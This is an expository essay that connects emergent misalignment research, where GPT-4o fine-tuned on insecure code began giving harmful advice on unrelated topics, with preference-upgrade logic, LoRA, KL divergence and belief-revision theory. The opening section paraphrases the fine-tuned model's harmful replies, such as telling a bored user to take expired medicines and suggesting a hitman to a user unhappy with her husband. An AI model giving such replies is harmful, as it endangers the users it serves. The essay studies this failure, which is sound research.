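# Emergent misalignment and the idea that a goal update changes only what it targets

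## Preference orders, fine-tuning and the question

Emergent misalignment is harmful or hostile behaviour that a language model shows on unrelated subjects after developers have trained it further on one narrow kind of task. Preference logic, a part of philosophical logic, describes how an agent ranks possible outcomes, and its dynamic versions describe how that ranking changes after a suggestion or command. Both subjects are relevant to the expectation that an update aimed at one goal should change that goal and leave the agent's other preferences as they were.

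*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) cast doubt on the expectation that a goal update changes only what it targets. The researchers trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 synthetic coding exercises. In each one, a user asked for help with a program, and the reply was code with a security hole in it and no comment. For instance, one user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code copies the file and then gives everyone on the machine permission to change it. The researchers expected the model to learn to write insecure code and nothing else. It did learn this, but it also made harmful suggestions to users whose messages had nothing to do with code. When a user said they felt bored, it suggested looking through the medicine cabinet for expired medicines that might make them woozy. When another said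 they had had enough of their husband, it suggested a hitman. Such answers made up about a fifth of the trained model's replies to a selected set of questions, and the original model gave none.

### Worlds and preference orders

In logic, a possible world is one way things could turn out, with every fact under discussion settled, so two yes-or-no facts make four worlds. In *For Better or for Worse*, van Benthem (2008) lets worlds stand for any objects that someone can evaluate and compare, such as the outcomes of a decision or the final positions of a game.

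A preference order specifies which worlds are at least as good as which others. In *Dynamic logic of preference upgrade*, van Benthem and Liu (2007) require only that this relation be reflexive (every world is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if a is at least as good as b, and b as c, then a is at least as good as c), so the agent need not be able to compare every pair. Two different worlds can therefore stand in any of four relations: the first is strictly better, the second is strictly better, the agent is indifferent because each is at least as good as the other, or the agent cannot compare them. Indifference and incomparability look alike from outside, since in both cases the agent has no favourite, but they respond differently when someone tries to change the agent's preferences.

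In van Benthem and Liu's example, a person is indifferent between taking a trip and staying at home. Their preference order has two links: the trip is at least as good as home, and home is at least as good as the trip. A friend says "Let's take a trip!" Taking the suggestion deletes the second link, leaving a one-way link, which is a strict preference for the trip. If the person had been unable to compare the two options, there would have been no link to delete and the suggestion would have changed nothing. It would have taken a command to add a link. Operations that turn one preference order into another in response to a trigger are called preference upgrades.

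If the worlds also differ in weather, there are four of them (trip or home, sun or rain) and six pairs to compare. Four pairs compare a trip with a day at home, and the friend's suggestion can change only these. The other two compare sun with rain, one on the trip and one at home, and they keep their order, so someone persuaded to take the trip still likes sunshine as much as before. Baltag and Renne (2016), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Appendix M*, describe the operation as deleting preferences for worlds where the suggested proposition is false over worlds where it is true, and no others.

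In the fine-tuning case, "the code is insecure" takes the place of the trip, and "the bored user gets a harmless reply" takes the place of the sun. An upgrade in favour of insecure code should leave the harmless reply ranked above the harmful one wherever the code is the same. In the fine-tuned GPT-4o, that ranking appears to have shifted, although nobody targeted it.

### Weights, loss and adapters

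Whether "shifted" is the right word depends on what training does to a language model. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts these weights when the model makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Developers first train a model on an enormous and varied body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and it is narrow when the examples are all of one kind of task.

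The model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. This sum is the answer's log-probability, which is zero if the answer is certain and more negative the less likely it is.

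Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write fine-tuning as a move from the old weights Φ₀ to new weights Φ₀ + ΔΦ that make the target answers as probable as possible. The quantity to maximise is

Σ log P(next target token | prompt, earlier target tokens),

summed over every token of every training example. With a minus sign in front, the same quantity is the loss, the number that training tries to lower. A target token with probability 0.1 adds 2.30 to the loss; at probability 0.9 it adds only 0.11. To lower the total, the training program computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. It then nudges the weights the other way, takes the next batch of examples and repeats.

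The sum includes only the training examples, so in the insecure-code case no term rewards or penalises a harmful reply to the bored user. But the model uses the same weights to reply to that user as it does to write code, so a step that lowers the loss on code can also change the probabilities of its other outputs.

Changing every weight of a large model is expensive. Hu and colleagues proposed low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, the adapter. Take one table of weights W₀ with d rows and k columns. In place of a free correction of the same size, training learns two thin tables: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is much smaller than d or k. For an input x the layer then computes

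W₀x + BAx.

B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. At rank one, A reduces the input to a single number, and the adapter pushes the output in a fixed direction, B, by an amount proportional to that number. For a square table 12,288 units wide, a size that occurs in OpenAI's GPT-3, a full correction has about 151 million entries and a rank-one adapter has 24,576. Hu and colleagues found that rank one or two could be enough for the tasks they tried. But an adapter's size is a poor guide to its effects. Betley and colleagues cite later work in which a single rank-one adapter was enough to produce emergent misalignment.

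### Log-probabilities as comparisons

Researchers can measure how probable a language model makes one answer relative to another, but the model has no explicit preference order over worlds. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the natural convention that, for a given prompt, a model ranks one answer at least as high as another if it gives the first at least as high a probability. This relation is reflexive and transitive, as a preference order must be. It is also complete, which the logic does not require, because any two probabilities can be compared.

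The difference between two answers' log-probabilities measures how strongly the model favors one over the other, which a ranking alone doesn't show. The margin here is the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus the log-probability of an aligned answer to the same prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before fine-tuning one harmless reply to the bored user has probability 0.02 and one harmful reply has 0.0001. The margin is ln(0.0001/0.02), about −5.3. After fine-tuning the two probabilities are 0.01 and 0.005, and the margin is about −0.7. The harmless reply still ranks first, but the harmful reply now appears once for every two harmless ones instead of once for every two hundred. Much of what matters in these experiments can therefore happen without any change in the ranking. Betley and colleagues tracked log-probabilities of this kind while they trained an open model from Alibaba,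 and on insecure code the figure for misaligned choices kept rising through the run.

The convention needs care because the probability of a text evidently reflects a great deal besides what the trainers wanted the model to favour. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one, so long answers tend to have low probabilities whatever their content. Chen and colleagues point this out and add that dividing by length may not solve the problem, since it is unclear how to generate text from the corrected figures. The same advice can also be worded in many ways, and its probability is divided among them. When Chen and colleagues tested models that developers had already tuned on human preferences, most gave the preferred answer the higher probability in fewer than 60 per cent of cases.

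A more basic worry is that log-probabilities may represent plausibility rather than preference. The logicians use almost the same ordered worlds for both, with plausibility meaning how likely an agent takes a world to be, and van Benthem jokes that only very wishful thinkers would confuse the two. A log-probability looks like a plausibility because it began as a prediction of the next piece of text. The case for treating it as something like a preference is that the model's predictions are also its output, so users receive the likelier answer more often. Van Benthem and Liu mention that an agent's preferences can be used to predict its behaviour. Reading preferences off log-probabilities reverses that inference, and the result depends on the assumption that there is a stable ranking behind the behaviour.

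### How far a distribution has moved

A margin concerns two answers. To measure how much a model's whole spread of answers has changed, researchers commonly use the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). For a new distribution Q and an old one P it is

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln [Q(x)/P(x)],

the log of the ratio between new and old probability, averaged over outcomes as the new distribution produces them. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

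Two outcomes are enough to see it work. Sort all replies to the bored user into harmless and harmful, and suppose that the original model gives them probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the fine-tuned model 0.80 and 0.20. Then

D(Q‖P) = 0.80 ln(0.80/0.99) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.01) ≈ −0.170 + 0.599 = 0.429.

Nearly all the change comes from the harmful reply, which has become twenty times as common. If the two models swap roles, the sum is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.80) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.20), or about 0.181. Unlike an ordinary distance, the divergence depends on direction, so anyone who calls a change small in this sense has to say in which direction and on which prompts they measured it.

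Developers already use D(Q‖P) to keep a model close to the original during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to get high scores from a second model that imitates human judgements of answers. Chen and colleagues give the usual formula, which subtracts from the score a multiple of the log-ratio between the new and original probabilities of the answer. The average of that log-ratio over the new model's answers is D(Q‖P). Ordinary fine-tuning on target answers, with the loss described above, has no such term.

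### The two questions

The broad shift can count only against the claim that fine-tuning is an upgrade of this kind, with the target that the developer had in mind. It cannot contradict the theorem that the other comparisons survive a suggestion, because that follows from how van Benthem and Liu define a suggestion's effect on a preference order, whatever happens inside GPT-4o. The claim about fine-tuning combines several assumptions, and the task is to find out which of them fails.

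The other question is whether we can still keep some notion of minimal change. To do so, we have to specify what is being measured. Training might change the weights very little and the answers a lot. It might keep the KL divergence low on most prompts and high on a few, or make one modest revision to the reasons or character behind the answers, which then changes many answers. Van Benthem distinguishes between telling an agent to make some minimal change after which a stated result holds and specifying exactly how the preference order should change. His logic does the second. Fine-tuning looks more like the first, since the loss specifies a result on the training examples and leaves open how the weights should reach it, but the loss itself doesn't require the change to be minimal.

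Both questions apply the logic beyond its original use. Van Benthem and Liu wrote it for idealised agents who hear a suggestion or a command and accept it. They say that a command reorders someone's preferences only if that person goes along with it, and van Benthem calls "suggestion" an informal reading of a formal operation. Neither offers a theory of neural networks. To apply the logic to training, one has to decide what the worlds are, choose a measurement such as log-probabilities to represent the order, and name the proposition that a set of insecure code examples promotes. That proposition could be the developer's description, "write insecure code", but the training examples are compatible with others.

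## How a preference upgrade limits what it changes

Once someone chooses the trigger proposition, van Benthem and Liu's logic determines every comparison the agent makes after the upgrade. Each of their operations is a rule for deleting or adding particular comparisons, so the rule shows which comparisons can change.

### Links and the preference modality

A link from s to t, written s ≤ t, means that t is at least as good as s. Van Benthem and Liu describe such links in a small formal language. Letters such as p stand for plain facts, and the usual signs combine them: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then", ↔ for "exactly when". They add a preference modality, ⟨pref⟩, where ⟨pref⟩ψ is true at a world s when ψ is true at some world t with s ≤ t. Two other operators do not depend on the order. Eψ means that ψ is true at some world, and Uψ means that ψ is true at all worlds.

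⟨pref⟩ψ is a weak claim. Every world is at least as good as itself, so the formula is true wherever ψ is true. Van Benthem and Liu therefore warn against reading it as "the agent prefers ψ". They combine it with the other operators to form statements closer to ordinary talk of preference.

### What a suggestion deletes

Van Benthem and Liu write ♯φ for the suggestion that φ. With ≤* for the order afterwards, the deletion in the trip example becomes a general rule:

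s ≤* t exactly when s ≤ t, unless φ is true at s and false at t.

The worlds, the facts true at each of them and the agent's information about which world is actual all stay the same.

Deleting links from a preference order can make it intransitive. This happens if a ≤ b, b ≤ c and a ≤ c, and we remove only the last link. Van Benthem and Liu point out that no general theorem about removing links rules this out, so they prove directly that a suggestion always leaves a proper preference order. The order stays reflexive because φ cannot be both true and false at one world, so the rule never deletes the link from a world to itself. For transitivity, suppose that s ≤* t and t ≤* u, but the link from s to u is missing. The old order was transitive, so it contained that link, and the suggestion must have deleted it. This means that φ is true at s and false at u. If φ is true at t, the suggestion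 would also have deleted the link from t to u. If φ is false at t, it would have deleted the link from s to t. Both cases contradict the assumption that these two links remain, so the link from s to u cannot be missing.

A suggestion can, however, destroy connectedness, the property that any two worlds are comparable. Suppose someone strictly prefers staying at home to taking a trip. The only link between the two worlds runs from the trip to home, and the suggestion "Let's take a trip!" deletes it. The person can then no longer compare the two, so the suggestion hasn't made them prefer the trip. Two opposite suggestions in a row also leave an indifferent person unable to compare the two worlds, because the first deletes the link in one direction and the second deletes the link in the other.

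A preference upgrade can also have side effects on what the agent knows. In an example from van Benthem and Liu, an agent cannot tell whether it is asleep or awake, but it prefers being asleep and knows that it does. Someone then suggests that waking life is not so bad, which deletes the one preference link from the waking world to the sleeping one. At the sleeping world, it is still true that the agent is asleep in some world at least as good, namely that world itself. At the waking world, this is now false. Since the agent cannot tell which world it is in, it no longer knows that it prefers sleep, even though the upgrade removed only one link and left the agent's information unchanged.

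### The reduction axiom

To reason about an upgrade before it happens, van Benthem and Liu add formulas of the form ⟨♯φ⟩ψ, which are true at a world when ψ is true there after φ is suggested. The central principle, number 11 in their list, is a reduction axiom that rewrites a claim about the new order as a claim about the old one.

⟨♯φ⟩⟨pref⟩ψ ↔ (¬φ ∧ ⟨pref⟩⟨♯φ⟩ψ) ∨ ⟨pref⟩(φ ∧ ⟨♯φ⟩ψ)

The left side is true at s when, after the suggestion, s still has a link to a world at least as good where ψ is true. The disjunct that begins with ¬φ covers the case where φ is false at s. The suggestion deletes no links that start at such a world, so any link s had before is still there. The other disjunct covers links that end at a world where φ is true, which the suggestion also leaves in place. A link from a world where φ is false to one where φ is true falls under both disjuncts, but this overlap is harmless.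 Van Benthem later added φ to the front of the last disjunct to separate the cases, and the two versions are equivalent.

The right side contains ⟨♯φ⟩ψ rather than ψ because ψ may itself be about preferences, in which case the upgrade can change whether it is true. If ψ is only about plain facts, the two are equivalent.

As a test, let p be "the person takes the trip" and ask where, after the suggestion, some day at home is at least as good as the current world:

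⟨♯p⟩⟨pref⟩¬p ↔ (¬p ∧ ⟨pref⟩¬p) ∨ ⟨pref⟩(p ∧ ¬p)

The first disjunct reduces to ¬p because every world is at least as good as itself, and the second is a contradiction. So the claim is true only at worlds where the person is already at home. Once the person has taken the suggestion, no day at home ranks equal to or above a trip.

The other axioms for suggestions are simpler. A suggestion leaves the truth values of plain facts unchanged, and the operator ⟨♯φ⟩ can be moved inside "not", "and", "knows" and E without changing them. Applying the axioms from the innermost suggestion outwards turns any statement about preferences after a series of suggestions into one about the original order. Van Benthem and Liu conclude that their axioms are complete, meaning that they yield every valid principle of the logic, and that a mechanical procedure can decide whether a formula is valid. In *Deontic Logic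 and Preference Change*, they describe the analogous reduction for announcements of fact by saying that the current model "pre-encodes" what will be true later.

### Deriving the axiom from a program

Nobody has to guess such axioms case by case. Propositional dynamic logic is a logic for reasoning about computer programs, and it can describe a way of moving from world to world as a program. The test ?φ stays at the current world if φ is true there and otherwise fails. The program a ; b performs a and then b, and a ∪ b performs either one. With R for the old links, van Benthem and Liu write the suggestion as

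R := (?¬φ ; R) ∪ (R ; ?φ).

In words, a new link is an old link that starts where φ is false or ends where φ is true. Three standard laws of the logic now do the work: ⟨a ∪ b⟩χ is equivalent to ⟨a⟩χ ∨ ⟨b⟩χ, ⟨a ; b⟩χ to ⟨a⟩⟨b⟩χ, and ⟨?φ⟩χ to φ ∧ χ. To derive axiom 11, let χ be ⟨♯φ⟩ψ, the claim that ψ will be true after the suggestion. The left side of the axiom requires a new link to a world where χ is true. Replacing the new links by their definition turns it into

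⟨(?¬φ ; R) ∪ (R ; ?φ)⟩χ.

The law for ∪ splits ⟨(?¬φ ; R) ∪ (R ; ?φ)⟩χ into ⟨?¬φ ; R⟩χ ∨ ⟨R ; ?φ⟩χ. By the laws for ; and ?, the first disjunct becomes ¬φ ∧ ⟨R⟩χ and the second becomes ⟨R⟩(φ ∧ χ). Since R is the relation that interprets ⟨pref⟩, these are the two disjuncts of axiom 11.

The same argument shows that every change of links definable in propositional dynamic logic without iteration has a complete set of reduction axioms. Any such definition is equivalent to a finite list of alternatives, each a finite chain of tests and old links, which can be broken down using the three laws. Iteration, which repeats a step any finite number of times, would make the list infinite. The result is about which operations the language can describe, and an operation can have reduction axioms without being local.

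### Putting every trigger-world on top

A suggestion only deletes links, so it cannot make an agent prefer something the agent previously ranked lower. A command should be able to. Consider four worlds, in each of which a model writes some code and answers an unrelated question. The initial order, best first, is:

1. secure code, helpful answer
2. insecure code, helpful answer
3. secure code, hostile answer
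4. insecure code, hostile answer

The trigger proposition is "the code is insecure". The most obvious rule for a command adds a link from every secure world to every insecure world and deletes nothing. Van Benthem and Liu mention this rule, which has a reduction axiom but can break transitivity. In the initial order, secure-helpful is at least as good as insecure-helpful. The command adds that insecure-hostile is at least as good as secure-helpful. Transitivity then requires insecure-hostile to be at least as good as insecure-helpful, but the new order has no such link.

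Repairing the order by adding every link that transitivity requires would make all four worlds equally good. The old links run from the bottom of the list to the top, and the command adds one from the top to the bottom, so together they form a cycle. A command about code would then leave the agent indifferent between helpful and hostile answers. The repair also needs the instruction "follow links any number of times", and the general result excludes that kind of iteration.

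Van Benthem and Liu's stronger upgrade avoids this by deleting links as well as adding them. It makes all φ-worlds better than all other worlds and keeps the old order within each of the two groups, or zones:

R := (?φ ; R ; ?φ) ∪ (?¬φ ; R ; ?¬φ) ∪ (?¬φ ; ⊤ ; ?φ)

Here ⊤ links every world to every world. The parts that contain R copy the old links inside each zone, and the part with ⊤ places the whole φ-zone above the rest. *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming* (Souza, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) describes the same operation as two edits. The first removes every link that ranks a world without φ at least as high as one with it, and the second adds every link in the opposite direction. Logicians call this radical or lexicographic upgrade. The second name refers to dictionary order, in which words are sorted by their first letter and only then by the next.

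In the example, the new order is:

1. insecure code, helpful answer
2. insecure code, hostile answer
3. secure code, helpful answer
4. secure code, hostile answer

Three of the six pairs of worlds have switched order. Insecure code with a hostile answer, initially the worst world, now ranks above the one that was initially best.

Radical upgrade uses no iteration, so it has a reduction axiom. With ⇑φ for the upgrade, it is

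⟨⇑φ⟩⟨pref⟩ψ ↔ (φ ∧ ⟨pref⟩(φ ∧ ⟨⇑φ⟩ψ)) ∨ (¬φ ∧ ⟨pref⟩(¬φ ∧ ⟨⇑φ⟩ψ)) ∨ (¬φ ∧ E(φ ∧ ⟨⇑φ⟩ψ)).

For example, we can check whether, after the upgrade, any hostile world will be at least as good as the world with insecure code and a helpful answer. The disjuncts that begin with ¬φ are false at the helpful world because its code is insecure. The remaining disjunct requires a hostile world with insecure code that was already at least as good before the upgrade, and there was none. So no hostile world will be at least as good after the upgrade.

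Van Benthem (2012) shows in *Two Logical Faces of Belief Revision* that the axioms for radical upgrade also determine the operation, since no other operation that changes only the order satisfies all of them. He states the theorem for axioms about conditional belief, where ≤ ranks worlds by plausibility. The draft also gives a shorter axiom for the modality itself, but this contains E(φ ∧ ⟨⇑φ⟩ψ) without restricting it to worlds where φ is false. Taken literally, the shorter axiom would make the answer to the question just asked yes, so van Benthem and Liu's longer version is the safe one to use.

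### Locality

The condition that protects the helpful answer can now be stated exactly. Let ≤ be the order before an upgrade with trigger φ, and ≤′ the order after it. The upgrade is local when, for all worlds s and t,

if φ is true at both or false at both, then s ≤′ t exactly when s ≤ t.

Suggestions and radical upgrade are both local because they change only links between worlds that disagree on φ. Suggestions only delete such links, while radical upgrade can also add them. Locality follows directly from each rule, with no assumption about the agent or what φ is about.

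The condition carries over to sequences. However many local upgrades an agent goes through, two worlds that agree on every trigger in the sequence keep their original order, since no step can touch that pair. (This assumes that the triggers are plain facts. A trigger about preferences may divide the worlds differently after each step.)

A preference upgrade can be local without being reversible. Suppose the agent in the example receives a second command, this time for secure code. Radical upgrade now ranks the secure worlds first, so the order from best to worst is secure-helpful, secure-hostile, insecure-helpful, insecure-hostile. Insecure-helpful ranked above secure-hostile in the initial order, but the second upgrade leaves it below. Radical upgrade overwrites every comparison between the zones, so the original comparison is no longer available to restore. Van Benthem and Liu remark that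 this kind of upgrade puts heavy emphasis on the last instruction, and they think it is too strong in many cases.

The condition also covers only the order of preference, so a preference that weakens without reversing does not violate it. Van Benthem and Liu acknowledge that many applications need degrees of preference and point to a companion system that adds and subtracts numerical utilities.

### Promoting only the best trigger-worlds

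Conservative upgrade is a gentler way to obey a command than radical upgrade, because it moves only the best φ-worlds to the top and leaves everything else in place. Van Benthem (2007), in *Dynamic logic for belief revision*, compares radical upgrade to a social revolution in which an underclass becomes the upper class, and conservative upgrade to co-opting the leaders of the underclass while the rest of the social order stays as it was. He gives complete axioms for both. He is writing about beliefs, but the operations on the order are the same for preferences.

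In the example, the best insecure world is the one with a helpful answer, and conservative upgrade moves it up one place. The order becomes insecure-helpful, secure-helpful, secure-hostile, insecure-hostile. This swaps one pair of worlds, while radical upgrade swaps three, but the best world has insecure code in both results. So an instruction that specifies only what the best world should be like can be satisfied with quite different amounts of change to the rest of the order. Theories of belief revision have postulates meant to choose between such results.

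Van Benthem assumes for convenience that all worlds are comparable, which makes conservative upgrade local too. The best φ-worlds already ranked above the other φ-worlds, so moving them to the top changes nothing inside the φ-zone. Without the assumption, locality can fail. Suppose there are three φ-worlds, a, b and c, where a is better than b, and c is comparable to neither. No φ-world is better than c, so c counts as one of the best, and the upgrade lifts it above everything outside the best group, including b. The agent previously had no ranking between b and c but now ranks c above b, so the order inside the φ-zone has changed. Radical upgrade would have left b and c incomparable.

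### From worlds to propositions

People seldom state preferences between complete worlds. They say that they prefer helpful answers to hostile ones, which compares two propositions, and each proposition is true at many worlds. A lifting is a rule that turns a ranking of worlds into a ranking of propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference dynamics* lists eight, of which two matter most here:

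- **Every–some:** every hostile world has a helpful world at least as good.
- **Every–every:** every helpful world is strictly better than every hostile one.

Van Benthem reports that logicians have never agreed on a single correct lifting, and suggests that this may be a virtue. In a game, a player might prefer one set of outcomes to another because its worst outcome is better than the other's best, which is close to every–every. The player could also reasonably compare only the best outcomes, which is more like every–some.

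Both liftings hold in the initial order. The table shows how each operation affects them when the trigger is "the code is insecure".

| Operation | Order afterwards | Every–some | Every–every |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | secure-helpful, insecure-helpful, secure-hostile, insecure-hostile | holds | holds |
| Suggestion | insecure-helpful above both hostile worlds; secure-helpful above secure-hostile; other pairs incomparable | holds | fails |
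| Conservative upgrade | insecure-helpful, secure-helpful, secure-hostile, insecure-hostile | holds | holds |
| Radical upgrade | insecure-helpful, insecure-hostile, secure-helpful, secure-hostile | holds | fails |

Under radical upgrade, every–every fails because of a single pair of worlds. The world with insecure code and a hostile answer now beats the world with secure code and a helpful answer. The agent therefore no longer prefers every helpful world to every hostile one, even though the command was only about code. It still prefers helpful to hostile among the secure worlds and among the insecure ones, but it will now give up more for insecure code, accepting a hostile answer to get it.

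A suggestion breaks every–every preference less visibly, by making that same pair, secure-helpful and insecure-hostile, incomparable. Secure-helpful is no longer strictly better than insecure-hostile, although no hostile world ranks level with or above a helpful one. This matters when writing the lifting as a formula. The natural candidate is U(helpful → ¬⟨pref⟩hostile), which is true when no hostile world is at least as good as any helpful one. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a formula of this kind captures strict every–every preference if the order is total. After the suggestion the order isn't total, and the formula stays true even though strict every–every preference no longer holds.

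Every–some preference survives all three operations in the table, but locality alone does not ensure this. Van Benthem and Liu calculate that, for plain facts, helpful is preferred to hostile after a suggestion of insecure code exactly when two conditions held beforehand: every hostile world had a helpful world at least as good, and every insecure hostile world had an insecure helpful world at least as good. The second condition is needed because a suggestion can remove a hostile world's links to better worlds in the other zone. The example meets this condition because insecure-helpful ranked above insecure-hostile from the start.

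If insecure code never came with a helpful answer, there would be no insecure-helpful world. The three remaining worlds, from best to worst, would be secure-helpful, secure-hostile and insecure-hostile. Every–some preference holds at first, because secure-helpful ranks above both hostile worlds. After a radical upgrade for insecure code, insecure-hostile ranks first and no helpful world is at least as good, so even the weaker lifted preference fails. The upgrade is still local, because it keeps secure-helpful above secure-hostile, and with only one insecure world there is no order among insecure worlds to preserve.

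A newly hostile ranking between propositions is therefore compatible with a perfectly local upgrade, so a test of locality has to compare worlds where the trigger has the same truth value. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, the bored user's conversation contains no code, so "the code is insecure" is false whether the model gives the harmless reply or the harmful one. If nothing else relevant to the trigger differs between those two worlds, no local upgrade for insecure code can reverse their ranking.

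## What minimal change means in theories of revision

Conservative upgrade reverses the order of fewer pairs of worlds than radical upgrade, so it seems the better choice if an update should change no more than it must. But change can be measured in other ways, and philosophers and computer scientists have argued over which to use since the 1980s, mostly in connection with beliefs. *Dynamics of Beliefs* gives the usual reason for keeping change small, which is that information is hard to obtain, so an agent should not discard it without a serious reason.

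### The AGM postulates

Most of this work starts from a theory that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, called AGM after their initials. It represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set K, which contains every logical consequence of its members. The new information is a sentence φ, and K ∗ φ is the belief set after the revision. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, lists the eight postulates, which in words come to this:

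1. K ∗ φ contains all its own logical consequences.
2. K ∗ φ contains φ.
3. K ∗ φ contains nothing beyond the consequences of K and φ together.
4. If φ is consistent with K, then K ∗ φ contains all of those consequences.
5. If φ is consistent, so is K ∗ φ.
6. Logically equivalent inputs give the same result.
7. and 8. If ψ is consistent with K ∗ φ, then revising by "φ and ψ" gives the same result as revising by φ and simply adding ψ.

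Suppose an engineer believes that a new language model's code is secure, its advice is harmless and its tone is polite. She then hears that the model is fast. Postulates 3 and 4 require her to add the new belief, draw the consequences and change nothing else.

Now suppose she hears that the code is insecure. This contradicts K, so postulate 4 no longer applies. Postulate 3 still applies but rules nothing out, because a contradiction entails every sentence. Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, call this a severe revision and remark that the postulates do not seem to require keeping as much as possible of the old beliefs in this case. Parikh (1999), in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, gives the extreme case, a "trivial update" that replaces all the old beliefs with the consequences of the news whenever the news contradicts K. The engineer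 would give up her beliefs about advice and tone because she had learned something about code. Aravanis calls this policy full-meet revision and notes that it satisfies all eight postulates.

What AGM revision does minimise is implausibility. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proved that a revision function satisfies the postulates exactly when, for each K, there is a ranking of all worlds by plausibility that determines its results. Any two worlds are comparable in this ranking, and if K is consistent, the worlds where K is true are the most plausible ones. Revision then follows one rule:

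worlds of K ∗ φ = the most plausible worlds in which φ is true.

Revision by φ selects the best-ranked worlds where φ is true (the φ-worlds), so what counts as minimal change depends on the ranking. Trivial update corresponds to a flat ranking, in which all the worlds outside K tie, and the postulates permit it. They also permit both radical and conservative upgrade, which put the best φ-worlds on top and so produce the same belief set after one revision.

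### Distance between worlds

Mukesh Dalal proposed in 1988 to get the ranking from a count. The vocabulary consists of atoms, sentences that have no logical parts, and the Hamming distance between two worlds is the number of atoms on which they differ. Dalal measures how far a world w is from a belief set K by the nearest world where K is true:

D(K, w) = the smallest Hamming distance between w and any K-world.

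Worlds at a smaller distance count as more plausible. Among the worlds where φ is true, revision therefore selects those in which the fewest atomic facts change.

Let the engineer's atoms be s (the code is secure), h (the advice is harmless) and p (the tone is polite). She believes all three, so K has a single world. When she learns that s is false, four worlds are possible. The one with harmless advice and a polite tone differs from K's world in one atom, two others differ in two, and the one with harmful advice and a rude tone differs in all three. Minimal change selects the closest world, so she keeps her beliefs about advice and tone, as most people would expect.

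### Relevance

Parikh gets the same answer without measuring distance. He starts by observing that a person has beliefs about many matters, such as where their children are, the state of their teeth and an upcoming election in India. If they turn out to be wrong about where their children are, their beliefs about the election should not change.

To state this exactly, divide the vocabulary into two parts, L₁ and L₂, that share no atoms. Suppose that K consists of the consequences of two sentences, A in L₁ and B in L₂. If the new information C belongs to L₁, Parikh's axiom P requires

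K ∗ C = (A revised by C within L₁) + B,

where + means adding B and drawing the consequences. He proves that every belief set has a unique finest division into independent subjects of this kind. The division depends on what the agent believes. Someone who believes only that Barbara is rich and that Susan is beautiful should not reconsider Barbara's wealth on finding that Susan is not beautiful. Someone who thinks that Barbara made her money as the agent of Susan, a beautiful model, has connected the two subjects, and the axiom no longer protects the belief about Barbara.

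Axiom P rules out trivial update, and Parikh shows that it is compatible with the first six AGM postulates. But it mainly limits which subjects an update can affect, and does less to limit how much changes within them. In one of his examples, an agent believes P, "Q or R", and S, then learns that P and Q are both false. Parikh's procedure keeps S because it is a separate subject. It drops "Q or R" because the new information involves Q, even though "Q or R" is consistent with that information. AGM does not imply Axiom P. *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance*, by Kourousias and Makinson, reports that a standard AGM construction can violate the axiom and shows how to modify AGM operations to satisfy it.

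### The choice of vocabulary

Dalal's distance and Parikh's axiom both depend on which sentences are treated as atoms, a choice that logic does not determine. Let u be the sentence "the code is secure exactly when the advice is harmless". The engineer could describe every world using s, u and p instead of s, h and p, since h is true exactly when s and u have the same truth value. She initially believes u because she believes both s and h. The table gives the distance from her original beliefs in each vocabulary.

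| World left after learning that the code is insecure | Distance with atoms s, h, p | Distance with atoms s, u, p |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless advice, polite tone | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful advice, polite tone | 2 | 1 |
| Harmless advice, rude tone | 2 | 3 |
| Harmful advice, rude tone | 3 | 2 |

With s, u and p as atoms, the model gives harmful advice in the nearest world. The engineer keeps her belief that code and advice go together, so she concludes that a model that writes insecure code must also give bad advice. Axiom P leads to the same conclusion in this vocabulary, because s, u and p are now separate subjects and new information about s must not change her beliefs about u.

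Parikh gives a domestic example of this. His children Vikram and Uma have gone to a film together, so probably both are home or neither is. He may reasonably treat "Vikram is home exactly when Uma is" as basic. When he finds Uma at home, he keeps that belief and concludes that Vikram is home too. Parikh regards this as a natural way to formalise some beliefs. His theorems hold for either choice of atoms, which defends the axiom as mathematics, but the agent must still decide which atoms suit the subject. Expecting training on insecure code to leave a model's advice unchanged means treating code and advice as separate atoms. Someone who thinks a model behaves consistently across tasks would treat the link between them as basic and expect the advice to change too.

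Locality doesn't have this problem, because two worlds agree or disagree on the trigger proposition however one describes them. But it preserves the ranking. If the engineer already found harmful advice more plausible than harmless advice among worlds with insecure code, a local upgrade would keep that comparison and she would come to expect harmful advice.

### Repeated revision

AGM describes single revisions and puts few constraints on what happens when a second piece of news arrives. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added four postulates for such sequences. Let the agent learn ψ and later φ:

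- **DP1:** if φ entails ψ, having learned ψ first makes no difference.
- **DP2:** if φ contradicts ψ, having learned ψ first makes no difference.
- **DP3:** if φ alone would lead the agent to believe ψ, the agent still believes ψ after learning both.
- **DP4:** if φ alone would not lead the agent to reject ψ, the agent does not reject ψ after learning both.

Darwiche and Pearl proved that each postulate corresponds to a condition on the ranking of worlds. DP1 and DP2 together are the locality condition of preference upgrade, applied to plausibility, so two worlds keep their order if the news is true in both or false in both. DP3 and DP4 add that a world where the news is true must not fall in the ranking relative to a world where it is false. The postulates preserve a set of comparisons between worlds, but the beliefs themselves may change a great deal.

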